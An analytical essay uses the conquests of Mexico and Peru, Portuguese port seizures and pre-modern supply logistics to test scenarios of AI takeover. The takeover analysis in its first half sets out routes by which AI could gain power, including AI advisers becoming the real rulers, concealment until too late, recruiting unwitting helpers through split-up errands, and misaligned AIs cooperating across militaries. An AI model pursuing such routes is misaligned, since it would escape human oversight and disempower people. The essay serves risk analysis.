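# Logistics, delay and friction in historical seizures of power, and what they imply for AI takeover scenarios

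## What takeover scenarios assume, and why history is used to test them

An AI takeover happens when AI systems acting against human wishes, or a small group of people using AI, seize decisive control of a state or the world. Writers on AI risk have described many ways this could happen, but critics complain that they pass quickly over supply, coordination, allies, slow institutions and the work of ruling a place after seizing it. Conquerors, coup plotters and chartered companies had to deal with all of these problems, so both sides use history as evidence. One side cites the few hundred Spaniards who brought down empires of millions in the sixteenth century, while the other asks what those Spaniards needed to succeed and whether an AI would have it.

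The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz brought the term "friction" into military theory. It means everything that makes an action slower, harder or less certain in practice than on paper. A late message or a lame horse matters little alone, but enough such problems will stop an army. Machines are subject to friction too. Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that the complexity and uncertainty of war tend to frustrate ambitious military automation, because commercial AI succeeds in institutional conditions that war may not provide.

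A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that nobody else can stop its holder. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) gives wildly superior military technology as an example. Someone can take over without starting with such a lead if the people who could have stopped them act too late or not at all.

Seizing power also differs from consolidating it. A group seizes power by taking its centre, such as a capital or a ruler, and consolidates it by making the whole territory obey afterwards, which can take far longer. Francisco Pizarro took the Inca emperor hostage at a parley soon after arriving in 1532, but *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) dates complete Spanish dominance of the region to 1572.

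### The simple model and three counterexamples

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that essay for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, to dispute a view of conquest he often encountered in conversation and reading. He described the view in a short talk in June 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. According to this view, an AI will probably appear first in a laboratory, with little money and few other resources. To take over, it would need more strength than the rest of the world combined, and only god-like intelligence or technology could close the gap.

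In a comment on the essay, Kokotajlo explained the reasoning more fully. An agent that needs more power than everyone else combined must either start with a great deal, as a major state does, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. The second could happen if AI began improving itself very rapidly in one place. Those who held the view thought this unlikely because they expected rapid improvement to be spread across many places, so a takeover by a small newcomer seemed far-fetched to them.

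Kokotajlo replied that small groups of newcomers had done it. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168. Kokotajlo already knew of those two cases, and guessed that if they were part of a pattern, there should be a third from the same period. He looked for one and found Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean. In 1506 Afonso helped the king of Portugal plan the capture of the ports that the region's trade passed through, and by Kokotajlo's account he had carried out the plan by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His enemies had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did.

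The Portuguese case matters to the argument because Afonso had no help from plague or civil war, while Peru was suffering both when Pizarro arrived. It is a weaker example because Afonso sought to hold strategic ports, left the empires behind them standing, and had more support from home than the two Spaniards.

### The four lessons

Kokotajlo drew four lessons from these cases, each about a handicap that did not prevent conquest. The first handicap is having a tiny share of the world's resources. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had, and he was cut off from resupply while his enemies fought at home. Spain and Portugal did send reinforcements, but neither committed anything close to its full strength. Diplomacy made up much of the difference, and Kokotajlo thought this should change how people picture an AI takeover. He suggested imagining a human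 faction with AI advisers fighting other humans, rather than robots fighting humans. The faction with AI advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down the people who do not.

The second lesson is that the Spaniards' advantage was, in Kokotajlo's judgment, real but modest. In the talk he noted that their guns took two minutes to reload and that many of them gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He argued that equipment alone could not explain the result. If Cortés had given all his gear to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, Kokotajlo doubted that they would have conquered Mexico, even with their better knowledge of the country. His self-described non-expert guess was that the Spaniards also had strategic and diplomatic cunning, which came from experience. The Spanish had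 already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa.

If the same holds for AI, a takeover might need no new physical technology. Better software for piloting drones, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and persuading people could be enough. Kokotajlo added that if he was wrong about the conquistadors' cunning, his conclusion became stronger, since they would then have won with less of an edge. That follows only if nothing else helped them win, and disease and luck may both have done so. When readers pressed him on disease, he first restricted his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then read three history books and withdrew the restriction.

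The third handicap is ignorance. Cortés had heard rumours of the wealth of the empire he set out to conquer but knew little else about it, and Pizarro and Afonso had to learn about local centres of power and rivalries as they went. An AI that started out knowing little about the world could also be dangerous if it learned quickly.

The fourth lesson is that conquerors can win despite disunity. Cortés defied his superiors and had to defeat a force sent to arrest him, while Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves before the conquest of Peru was over. Kokotajlo said he was astonished that such people could split their opponents into factions and win, when the reverse could as easily have happened. He expected AIs to coordinate well enough to do the same even while competing fiercely with one another. This lesson has the least support of the four, because he did not fully explain why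 Spanish quarrels did so little harm, which makes it hard to know whether the same would hold for AIs.

He wrote that he was not a historian and that a single set of cases could be suggestive without proving anything about AI.

### Takeover as a diplomatic process

In the talk, Kokotajlo also proposed an alternative to the model he criticized. "Military takeover is a diplomatic process", he said, in which the conqueror convinces people to obey, either by defeating rivals in battle or by offering a better Schelling point than they do. In game theory, a Schelling point is an option people converge on without any agreement, because each expects the others to choose it. A claimant whom everyone expects to win attracts obedience for that reason alone. This may be why it helped Cortés and Pizarro to present themselves as envoys of a great kingdom.

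A conqueror can start small and win allies for the next battle with each victory, so he does not have to beat all his rivals at once. Some rivals join him without a fight.

An invented example shows the difference between the models. Suppose that a force of strength 10 faces ten rivals of strength 8 each. Together the rivals have 80, so under the simple model the force loses. Now suppose that it fights them one at a time, gains half the strength of each rival it beats, and suffers no losses. It has 14 after one victory, 18 after two, and 34 after six, when the four remaining rivals have only 32 between them. Until that sixth victory, the remaining rivals could have defeated it by uniting. The diplomatic model therefore requires both that the rivals stay apart and that the beaten ones change sides. If either condition fails, the attacker again needs more strength than everyone else combined.

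One commenter on Kokotajlo's talk compared the process to an epidemic. Once the advantage passes some threshold, the extent of the conquest may depend more on how many people there are to conquer than on how large the advantage was. Another commenter, more cautious about the same events, agreed that outsiders can find local support in the first stages of a war. But this does not show that each conquest pays for the next, the commenter argued, because a newly taken territory is expensive to run and its new rulers control it poorly. The two disagree about consolidation, which Kokotajlo's short statement of the model mostly does not address.

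His model also extends beyond its military examples. When asked which technologies a would-be conqueror should pursue, he said that an AI takeover would realistically be mostly non-military.

### The same history as a list of obstacles

About two years after the essay, Kokotajlo answered a critic who thought the usual takeover stories were superficial. The critic doubted that an AI could greatly speed up science merely by thinking more, build new weapons quickly, or win the loyalty of large numbers of people. Kokotajlo strongly disagreed with the critic's conclusions but agreed that the subject was understudied. As far as he could tell, "there just isn't a science of takeover". He pointed to military science, knowledge of how to win elections, and a few books on seizing power in dictatorships, but he knew of no general study of how agents build up influence over long periods in a world full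 of other agents.

Without such a science, the same episodes can support the opposite reading, in which Kokotajlo's narrative is a record of things that had to go right. Cortés needed allies who resented Aztec rule. By Kokotajlo's own account, the conquistadors were nearly wiped out several times, and both Cortés and Pizarro nearly starved. A reader can turn these facts into a list of obstacles and ask how any takeover scenario gets past each one.

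Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, takes this approach to hard power, the ability to compel by physical force. The essay responds to people who see recent break-ins by AI agents as the first steps towards an armed overthrow of governments. Steckler, who once commanded a military company equipped with attack helicopters and drones, argues that an AI would first have to want to seize power and be able to defeat or deter armed forces, and that people would have to be careless enough to let it get that far. It would then need to take over existing weapons, build its own, induce soldiers and leaders to stand down, or combine these methods. Steckler uses history to show how slowly armies change, noting that some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s.

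Steckler grants that no single obstacle is insurmountable but argues that the obstacles compound. If a takeover required five independent things to go right, each with a 70% chance, it would succeed about 17% of the time. However, if an AI had three independent routes, each with that 17% chance, the odds that at least one would work rise to about 42%. Both calculations assume independence, which is doubtful. A system able to overcome one obstacle is more likely to be able to overcome the rest, while an alarm raised on one route would put defenders on guard along the others. Much of the disagreement between the two readings of history is about how the obstacles depend on each other.

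The conquistadors showed that a small force can conquer a large empire, so an analogy with them can refute the claim that such a takeover is impossible. It can also show where a plan is likely to run into trouble. But it cannot supply the odds of an AI takeover, because everyone involved in those conquests had human needs and acted at human speed, and because people remember the conquests that succeeded.

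The analogy does let us ask, for each obstacle, whether AI would remove it, reduce it, leave it in place or add a new one. All four answers have some support.

- **Remove.** Soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that as autonomous systems replace soldiers and officers, their independent judgment goes too, and control can collapse to a single point at the top.
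- **Reduce.** Cortés had to discover the politics of Mexico as he marched. A fast learner would spend less time in that state of ignorance, though it would still have to find out whom it could trust.
- **Leave.** Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of military equipment, and judges that a swarm of agents with total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it.
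- **Add.** The defenders will have AI as well. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares this to the police, who need cars to catch criminals in cars.

How much a given obstacle would hinder an AI can change over time. Steckler's helicopters are safe from software because people operate them and they are generally offline. Cotra expects every country's military to eventually depend wholly on AI to protect itself against the others, and if that happens, the obstacle would be much smaller.

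### Misaligned AI and people using AI

It also matters who is attempting the takeover. A misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve, starts without legal authority or soldiers of its own. It has to get hold of machines or human helpers, and probably has to hide what it is doing until it is too late to stop. It may find allies among other misaligned AIs. Cotra points out that if such systems ran both the American and the Chinese armed forces, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed.

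People who use AI to seize power may start with far more than a misaligned AI would. A head of government, for example, already commands the army and does not have to explain why they are giving it orders. But these people need to be sure that their AI obeys them, which a misaligned AI acting for itself does not, and their opponents know exactly who they are. Torges puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. The estimate combines gut judgments with a simple model, and Torges gives wide ranges for it. Most of the risk involves a head of government, while routes that involve only the leader of an AI company come to about 8%. The main reason Torges gives for the lower figure is that officials in the company's own government can see its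 power growing and can intervene.

Some scenarios start as one kind and become the other. In the one Kokotajlo imagined, a faction with AI advisers starts with everything its human members have, including their offices, money and standing, so the advisers don't need to acquire these for themselves. Their difficulty comes later, when they need the humans who still hold the offices to keep taking their advice.

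## Local allies: how small forces conquered Mexico and Peru

Nearly all the soldiers who captured the Aztec capital in 1521 were local people with their own reasons for fighting. Spaniards made up no more than 1% of the attacking force, according to a 2007 *Military History* article that HistoryNet republished. Anyone who treats the conquest as a precedent for an AI takeover has to explain why tens of thousands of people sided with the invaders and whether anyone would side with an AI.

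### Cortés in Mexico, 1519 to 1521

The Aztecs dominated central Mexico from Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people. They took tribute from the cities they defeated but usually left the local rulers in place. A newcomer could therefore negotiate with these rulers, who often resented the Aztecs.

Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in April 1519 with about 500 men. He had left Cuba without the governor's permission and risked execution if he went back. He allied with Cempoala, a city whose people disliked Aztec rule, and founded a port at Vera Cruz. According to Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003), he sent one ship to Spain that July to justify himself to the king and scuttled the rest so his men could not turn back. About 300 Spaniards marched inland with him.

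Around the start of September they reached Tlaxcala, a confederation of four small kingdoms that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. Its population was about 150,000, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala*. The Tlaxcalans placed a small armed party in the Spaniards' path, perhaps to see what they would do. Cortés sent horsemen to seize it, and a hidden army of about 3,000 attacked him. Within days the Tlaxcalans had killed about 50 of his men and wounded most of the others. The survivors were short of food and ammunition, and many wanted to return to the coast. In *Xicotencatl*, a study of the general who led the attacks, Hassig judges that Cortés was bound to lose if the war went on.

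A struggle for dominance between two of Tlaxcala's four kings saved Cortés. Xicotencatl the Elder, whose son commanded the army, stood to gain from a victory, while his rival, Maxixcatl, would benefit if the war went badly. As losses mounted, the kings decided on peace and ordered the son, Xicotencatl the Younger, to stop fighting. He refused until Maxixcatl's commander withdrew his troops and the soldiers of an allied city left with them. On 23 September the Spaniards entered Tlaxcala as allies.

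The Spaniards went on to Cholula, where they massacred the city's nobles. Spanish accounts justify the massacre by citing a plot and a hidden Aztec army. Hassig finds no evidence of the army and thinks the Tlaxcalans prompted the attack. Cholula had recently switched its allegiance to the Aztecs, and it was not on the way to Tenochtitlan. The attack removed a threat to Tlaxcala and committed the Spaniards to opposing the Aztecs.

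On 8 November they entered Tenochtitlan without a fight. Most textbooks end the story there, as Fitch (2004) notes in *Some Interpretive Ideas*, although the war had barely begun. Cortés later told the king of Spain that he had taken the emperor, Moctezuma, prisoner within a week and governed through him for months.

Townsend doubts this. The Spaniards depended on their hosts for every meal, in a city where they were outnumbered about 500 to one. Cortés sent nobody word of his supposed success, although he had men who could build a ship to carry the news. He also had a legal motive to claim an early surrender. The king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so it helped if Moctezuma had submitted before his people rebelled. Townsend thinks Cortés probably seized Moctezuma in April 1520, when a Spanish force larger than Cortés's own landed to arrest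 Cortés. If so, Cortés acted in desperation and held Moctezuma for under three months, which makes the episode much weaker evidence that a small group can run an empire by controlling its ruler.

Cortés left about 200 men in the city, marched to the coast, defeated the newcomers in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army. While he was away, his men slaughtered people at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned, but on 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fled at night along the causeways, and he lost two thirds of his men. By Hassig's count, more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans had died in the campaign by then.

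The Tlaxcalans could have killed the survivors, and Xicotencatl the Younger argued against taking them back. The kings renewed the alliance but now also demanded lordship over three other cities. Over the following months, ships brought Cortés men, horses and weapons. He attacked cities near Tlaxcala, while the Tlaxcalans cut timber for thirteen small warships to control the lake. In Tetzcoco, on the lake shore, a claimant to the throne brought his faction over to the Spanish side. When Cortés counted his own troops on 28 April 1521, he had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 other foot soldiers.

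The siege lasted from 26 May to 13 August. Kokotajlo puts the attackers at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. These ranges are wide because the conquistadors exaggerated and nobody kept reliable counts. On 30 June the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards on a causeway, and many of the allies went home but later came back. The usual explanation for their return is that Aztec priests had predicted a great victory within eight days and it had not come. Townsend notes that in Cortés's account the allies return just after another ship arrives with gunpowder and crossbows.

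### Who was using whom?

Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) describes how the local warriors and porters who supported the Spaniards greatly outnumbered them. Some kept fighting in other regions for years after the capital fell. In 1560 the rulers of one city, Huejotzingo, reminded the king of Spain that they had served in campaigns as far away as Guatemala. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight recent books, reports that Restall now finds the phrase "native allies" too centred on the Spaniards, because many local leaders took the initiative in forming the alliances.

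The Tlaxcalans had a military reason to ally with the Spaniards. Armies in central Mexico fought in lines, and usually won by breaking through the enemy's line and attacking its flanks. This was hard when both sides had the same weapons. Spanish guns, crossbows and horsemen could open a gap, but the Spaniards were too few to exploit it. The Tlaxcalans had tens of thousands of soldiers who could. The Aztecs had also encircled the Tlaxcalans, and might have conquered them within two decades. A summary of Hassig's *Mexico and the Spanish conquest* calls the conquest a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards exploited.

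Townsend puts more weight on force. Cortés burned more than ten villages before Tlaxcala made peace, and he attacked unfriendly towns again after the flight from Tenochtitlan. Moctezuma offered a year's tax relief to those who stayed loyal, but this was worth little to people under immediate threat from Spanish horsemen. Townsend argues that technology kept the alliance together, and that ships mattered most because they could keep bringing more Spaniards.

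The two explanations fit together. Tlaxcala wanted the Aztecs beaten, and Spanish weapons and ships gave it reason to expect that they would be. The historians seem to disagree about how much depended on Tlaxcala's choice. Townsend thinks Europeans would have conquered the Aztecs eventually, with Cortés or with a later expedition. The *Military History* article argues that the Tlaxcalans could have made Cortés just another failed adventurer. Both may be right, since Europeans could keep sending expeditions and did not need any particular one to succeed.

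The allies also misjudged what they were agreeing to. In central Mexico, a victorious city took tribute and left its subjects to govern themselves. But Spain was building an empire of direct control, as the archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). Tlaxcala did bargain for partial self-government and kept it for the rest of the century. Other allies did worse, and Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards broke treaties they had signed.

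Power had begun to shift from Tlaxcala to Cortés before the capital fell. Shortly before the siege, Cortés hanged Xicotencatl the Younger for desertion, though he punished no other ally for leaving. Hassig thinks desertion was an excuse. Cortés had depended on Tlaxcala for shelter a year earlier, but he now had the support of Tetzcoco and no longer needed Tlaxcala to build his ships, so he could risk killing its most dangerous commander.

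### Pizarro in Peru

Before setting out, Pizarro asked Cortés for advice, but the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Their empire stretched from Quito to Santiago. Cartwright (2016), in *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire*, attributes its weakness to poorly integrated subjects, an epidemic and a civil war over the throne. When Pizarro arrived in 1532, Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in that war.

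The two men met in the town of Cajamarca on 16 November. According to Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest*, 168 Spaniards ambushed Atahualpa, seized him and massacred his guards. His remaining forces nearby held back, probably because they were shocked and feared that the Spaniards would kill him. Atahualpa offered to fill a large room with gold and a smaller one with silver for his freedom. While the treasure came in, Pizarro gave the Incas orders through him.

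According to EBSCO, Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro arrived with more men in February 1533, and they demanded a share of the ransom. The Spaniards collected the ransom but killed Atahualpa after a summary trial because they feared a revolt. They then marched on the capital, Cuzco, with help from some of the Inca generals, and took it that November. From there they governed through puppet Inca rulers, one of whom later led a great rebellion.

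Pizarro therefore gained power differently from Cortés, who gathered a coalition of outsiders and used it to attack the centre. Pizarro captured the centre first, and people who were used to obeying Atahualpa kept obeying him in captivity. Cortés also took Moctezuma hostage, but gained little from it. The upper nobles chose the Aztec king, and they had a successor ready after Moctezuma's death. Atahualpa had just beaten the other main claimant, so the Incas had no obvious replacement. This may be why Atahualpa was a much more valuable hostage than Moctezuma, although differences in timing and luck could also explain it.

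The evidence for Peru is thinner. Dyck summarizes Alan Covey's *Inca Apocalypse* (2020), which warns that most of the printed accounts came from Spaniards who had not taken part in the conquest. Covey also found that Andean soldiers fought alongside the various Spanish factions, and that Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, which began to reduce the invaders' technical lead.

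### The dispute over disease

After Kokotajlo published his essay on the conquistadors, the researcher Matthew Barnett objected that it had left out the main cause of their success. Barnett read historians as saying that smallpox and other diseases from Europe, Asia and Africa did more to destroy the American empires than weapons or strategy. He used Africa as a test case, because Europeans conquered most of it only in the late nineteenth century, though many African societies had technology no better than the Aztecs' or Incas'. Africans had immunity to the diseases that killed Native Americans, and Europeans had little protection from malaria until they had quinine.

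Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He added that if a small force beats an empire 10,000 times its size after disease has killed 90% of the population, it has still beaten an enemy 1,000 times its size, which is nearly as surprising. Barnett thought Kokotajlo was wrong to treat a society as weakening only in proportion to its deaths. When 90% of the people die, he argued, the chain of command also breaks down, and the survivors may be unable to act together at all.

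For a time Kokotajlo accepted part of the criticism and added the caveat about times of chaos. He then wrote down predictions before reading more history, and was 80% confident that he would end up giving Cortés more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease. After reading, he put the chance definitely above 10% and possibly above 50%, and he withdrew the caveat. His new estimate is a good reason to reject the claim that disease explains everything, but he should not have dropped the caveat entirely, because the estimate still leaves a large chance that Cortés would have lost without smallpox.

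One of Kokotajlo's reasons is that Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, but Townsend disputes that claim. Kokotajlo's reading included the nineteenth-century historian William Prescott. The books in Dyck's review are mostly attempts to get away from Prescott's way of telling the conquest, in which everyone else only reacts to what European men do.

The dates still support Kokotajlo on a narrower point, that disease cannot explain why Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, first chose him. Tlaxcala joined Cortés in September 1519 and took him back in the summer of 1520, but the epidemic did not peak in Tenochtitlan until that autumn. Smallpox killed the new Aztec king, but it also hurt Cortés's side by killing Maxixcatl, his chief supporter in Tlaxcala, whose heir was a boy of twelve or thirteen.

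Barnett's case is stronger for Peru. He cited evidence that smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir around 1526, and that their deaths set off the civil war that Pizarro found. If so, disease helped create the divisions that Pizarro exploited.

Historians now generally don't attribute the conquests to a single cause. The books Dyck reviews put less weight on the popular explanations, technology and disease, and more on alliances. Covey plays down technology and disease in Peru. Townsend gives technology the leading role but accepts that disease may not have been decisive, because it weakened both the Aztecs and Cortés's allies. Brown University lists superior technology, local alliances, disease and civil war together. The dispute matters for AI because Barnett and Kokotajlo drew different lessons from it. Barnett thought people should worry about AI causing pandemics, while Kokotajlo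 replied that civil wars and other upheavals are common enough for a small group to find an opening without a pandemic.

### A model of cumulative recruitment

A simple formula describes the cumulative recruitment in Kokotajlo's diplomatic model, where each victory brings in allies for the next. Suppose that a force of size F loses a fraction *l* of its members in each battle and, if it wins, gains recruits equal to a fraction *r* of its size before the battle. After *n* victories in a row its size is:

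F(1 − *l* + *r*)^*n*

If a force of 500 loses 20% of its people in each battle it wins but gains recruits equal to its size before the battle, it has 900 people after the first victory. Each further victory also multiplies its size by 1.8.

| Victories | Size of force | Original members left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 900 | 400 |
| 2 | 1,620 | 320 |
| 4 | 5,249 | 205 |
| 6 | 17,006 | 131 |
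| 8 | 55,100 | 84 |
| 10 | 178,523 | 54 |

After ten victories, the force has about 178,500 members, close to the upper estimate for the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. It grows this large only if the founders keep winning and gain more people than they lose.

As the last column shows, the force comes to depend almost entirely on its recruits. By the tenth victory only 54 of the original 500 are left, about one in 3,300 of the whole force. Suppose that the force loses its seventh battle and the recruits, who joined because they expected to win, go home. At most 131 people remain, deep in hostile country. If two thirds of them die in the retreat, as happened to Cortés's men in 1520, the number falls to 44. Nobody has a reason to join them after that, so the force stops growing.

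A long run of victories is also unlikely. With a 90% chance of winning each battle, the force has about a 35% chance of winning ten in a row. At 80%, the chance is about 11%. The force also runs out of people to recruit, since the tenth victory in this example has to bring in about 99,000.

Cortés's campaign departed from the model in two ways. First, his most important gain came after a war he was losing, when Tlaxcala decided he would be useful. A few rulers could commit whole armies, so he needed a handful of agreements more than a long run of battles. Second, his worst defeat did not end the process, because Tlaxcala still had an enemy it could not beat alone and ships kept bringing replacements for the Spanish dead. One defeat is fatal to a force if its recruits joined only because they expected to win and it has no outside source of replacements.

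A group of AI agents that lost some of its members might be able to replace them by starting new copies, if it still had computers to run them on. Its human and institutional allies would be much harder to replace.

### Who would ally with an AI, and why?

The Mexican case suggests looking for an AI's potential allies first among people who are losing. A government that expects defeat by a stronger neighbour might accept help from an AI it does not trust, as Tlaxcala accepted help from the Spaniards it had been fighting. A faction inside a government or company might do so to beat its rivals, as Maxixcatl did. Neither would have to want AI rule. Others could join because they feared the AI or expected it to win anyway.

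Cortés had to show himself to his allies, but an AI could pose as a person or an ordinary company, and some of its helpers might never know they were helping an AI. This would make recruitment easier, but it would not help much when the AI needed someone to commit an army, because a government would want to know who was asking.

The AI would also find it harder to make believable promises. Tlaxcala's rulers tried to bind the Spaniards to them by giving their daughters as wives to Cortés's captains, and they could see what Cortés did at Cholula. An AI has no family to marry into, and a copy of it could be breaking the same promise elsewhere. Modern governments also know what happened to the Aztecs and Incas. Their best protection might be to ask for payment in advance, or for control over the computers the AI runs on.

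James Fodor, the critic whom Kokotajlo answered in 2022, argued that leaders such as Napoleon and Genghis Khan owed their power less to intelligence than to their ability to make people follow them. They won followers through personal presence, oratory, social skill and a record of success. Fodor found it much less clear how an AI communicating by text or video could inspire the same loyalty. It would depend on any human front man to keep its followers, and governments could freeze its accounts if it relied on money. Fodor also questioned how an AI would learn to manipulate people, since ordinary training methods did not seem able to teach that skill.

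Kokotajlo replied that many people have ruled from behind the throne without a title, although the officials they relied on sometimes turned against them. He expected AIs to learn about people by reading the internet and talking with millions of users.

Cortés is a difficult case for Fodor's argument, because at first he could not speak directly to the people he recruited. Fitch quotes one of Cortés's soldiers, who explained that messages passed through two interpreters. Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard, spoke a Mayan language, and a local woman known as Malinche spoke both that language and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Cortés did need the personal loyalty of his own Spaniards, whom he led in person, but the kings of Tlaxcala supplied most of the soldiers as part of a bargain. Fodor's point therefore applies best to an AI that needs a devoted core of followers, and less to one that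 can offer existing powers something they want.

### What AI persuasion and hiring have shown so far

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the most direct test of persuasion at a distance. The study measured how far the opinions of almost 77,000 people in Britain moved when they talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

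Extra training aimed at persuasion raised an AI model's persuasive effect by up to 51%, while tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, mainly by filling the conversation with facts and figures, though about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

This is strong evidence against two of Fodor's doubts, since it shows that a model can change minds through text alone and that developers can train it to do so better. But the participants were in a paid study and risked nothing by agreeing with a statement, while Cortés needed people who would risk death. A 16-point shift could matter a great deal in an election and still have very little effect on whether a soldier fires on his own government.

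People can also grow attached to an AI without ever meeting it in person. When OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026 despite further protests. These users cared enough to campaign for a model, but that is a much smaller step than helping one seize power.

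An AI that cannot inspire loyalty may still be able to pay for help. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude could ask staff at a partner company to restock the shelves for an hourly fee. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts. That was a 2025 model, so its poor business sense is weak evidence about current ones. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can book people for physical tasks, opened in February 2026. A *Wired* reporter who offered to work through it found that the jobs were largely publicity for AI start-ups.

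AI agents can already get people to do physical work for them without winning their loyalty. An agent could split a job into small errands so that no worker sees the whole plan. This would help it collect equipment or maintain machines, but it is a poor way to raise an army, because workers can walk away when a task looks dangerous. Governments can also block the payments, and could use AI to look for suspicious patterns in the jobs on offer.

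AI has therefore made it easier to find, talk to and pay people, but it has done less to make them stay when things go wrong. The Tlaxcalans took Cortés back after he had lost most of his army because they still needed to defeat the Aztecs. An AI in the same position would need allies with an equally strong reason of their own, and a government already at war is more likely to have such a reason than hired workers are.

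## Supply: what a force must carry and consume

Cortés's allies fought beside his men, fed them and carried his equipment. This spared him much of a problem that limited armies for thousands of years: the people and animals who carry food also eat it. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a series on a military history blog, puts an adult man's needs at 2,000 to 3,200 calories a day, with heavily loaded soldiers near the top of that range. Armies with gunpowder still had this problem, and cannon added to it because the people and animals hauling them needed food too.

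### Why carriers limit range

The historian Donald Engels studied the problem in a 1978 book on the logistics of Alexander the Great's army. The core of it fits in one formula. Suppose that N soldiers carry only their weapons, and that P porters each carry a load of food weighing C. Everyone eats an amount c each day. The porters set out with PC of food, and the whole party eats (N + P)c a day, so the number of days the food lasts is:

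D = PC / ((N + P)c)

History Hit's *How Did Alexander the Great Sustain His Army?* gives a soldier's minimum as 3 lb of grain a day. If each soldier has one porter carrying 80 lb of grain, the two eat 6 lb a day and the load lasts 13 days. Doubling the number of porters adds only about four days, because the new porters eat as well.

The formula is equivalent to C/c multiplied by P/(N + P), the porters' share of the whole party. That share is always less than one, so D can never reach C/c, the time a porter would take to eat his own load, which here is just under 27 days. The table shows how quickly the number of porters needed rises as D approaches this limit.

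| Days of food | Porters per soldier | People to feed per 1,000 soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 1,600 |
| 15 | 1.3 | 2,300 |
| 20 | 3 | 4,000 |
| 25 | 15 | 16,000 |
| 26 | 39 | 40,000 |

If each soldier also carries 30 lb of food, an army with one porter per soldier has enough for 18 days instead of 13, but the upper limit does not change. An army that expects to find no food at its destination must save half its supply for the way back. At 15 miles a day, 13 days of food is enough to go about 100 miles and return.

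Supplies last far fewer days in dry country, where a force must also carry water. History Hit adds half a gallon per soldier per day, which weighs about 4 lb. If porters have to carry that too, their supplies last less than six days instead of 13. A mule needs 10 lb of grain, 10 lb of straw and eight gallons of water a day. On a route without grass, a mule carrying 200 lb of feed would use up its whole load in ten days, or in little more than two if the load had to include its water. Macmillan's *Taking Measure*, a textbook exercise based on Engels's data, estimates that Alexander's men and animals could carry only about four days' provisions.

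The classicist N. G. L. Hammond saw how hard it was to supply troops by mule in occupied Greece during the Second World War. In what his *Army Transport in the Fifth and Fourth Centuries* (1983) calls an extreme example, 360 mules and 130 muleteers took twelve days to bring supplies 150 miles to 50 British soldiers. Seventy of the 360 loads were fodder for the mules.

### Ways round the limit

An army can reduce its supply needs by taking fewer people who neither fight nor carry food. Alexander's father, Philip II of Macedon, banned women from the march and allowed only one servant for every ten infantrymen and one for each cavalryman. According to History Hit's *The Need for Speed*, this let his army move faster and stay in the field much longer than its Greek rivals.

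Water transport nearly removes the limit, because a few sailors can move an enormous load. A crew of ten carrying 100,000 lb of grain could sail for nine years before eating it all. But boats need a river or coast that goes the right way, and an army that relies on them risks running out of supplies if they do not arrive.

Depots let an army restock at each stop, but someone has to fill and guard them. Foraging, or taking food from the country along the route, works while the army keeps moving through farmland. It fails where famine or an earlier army has left no food to take. Local suppliers are often the best source because they already have food and animals and know the roads, but they must be willing to help or too frightened to refuse.

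### The brigantines of Tlaxcala

Cortés relied on local suppliers for the most ambitious transport project of his war. He used thirteen brigantines, warships with sails and oars, against Tenochtitlan because Aztec canoes could attack anyone on the causeways. The timber for the ships was in Tlaxcala, more than 60 miles from the lake across mountains and enemy territory.

*Masters of the Land* (Fabian, 2024) reconstructs what followed. In September 1520 the shipbuilder Martín López went to Tlaxcala, where local workers felled trees, carried the timber to a river and shaped it into numbered pieces. (Noticonquista, 2020, a Mexican university's history site, dates the start of building to October.) Twelve of the ships were to be 40 to 42 feet long and the flagship 48 feet. In December about 1,000 porters set off to fetch the anchors, sails, rigging and ironwork that Cortés had saved from his old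 ships on the coast. The builders dammed the river to make it deep enough, tested at least one ship, and then took it apart.

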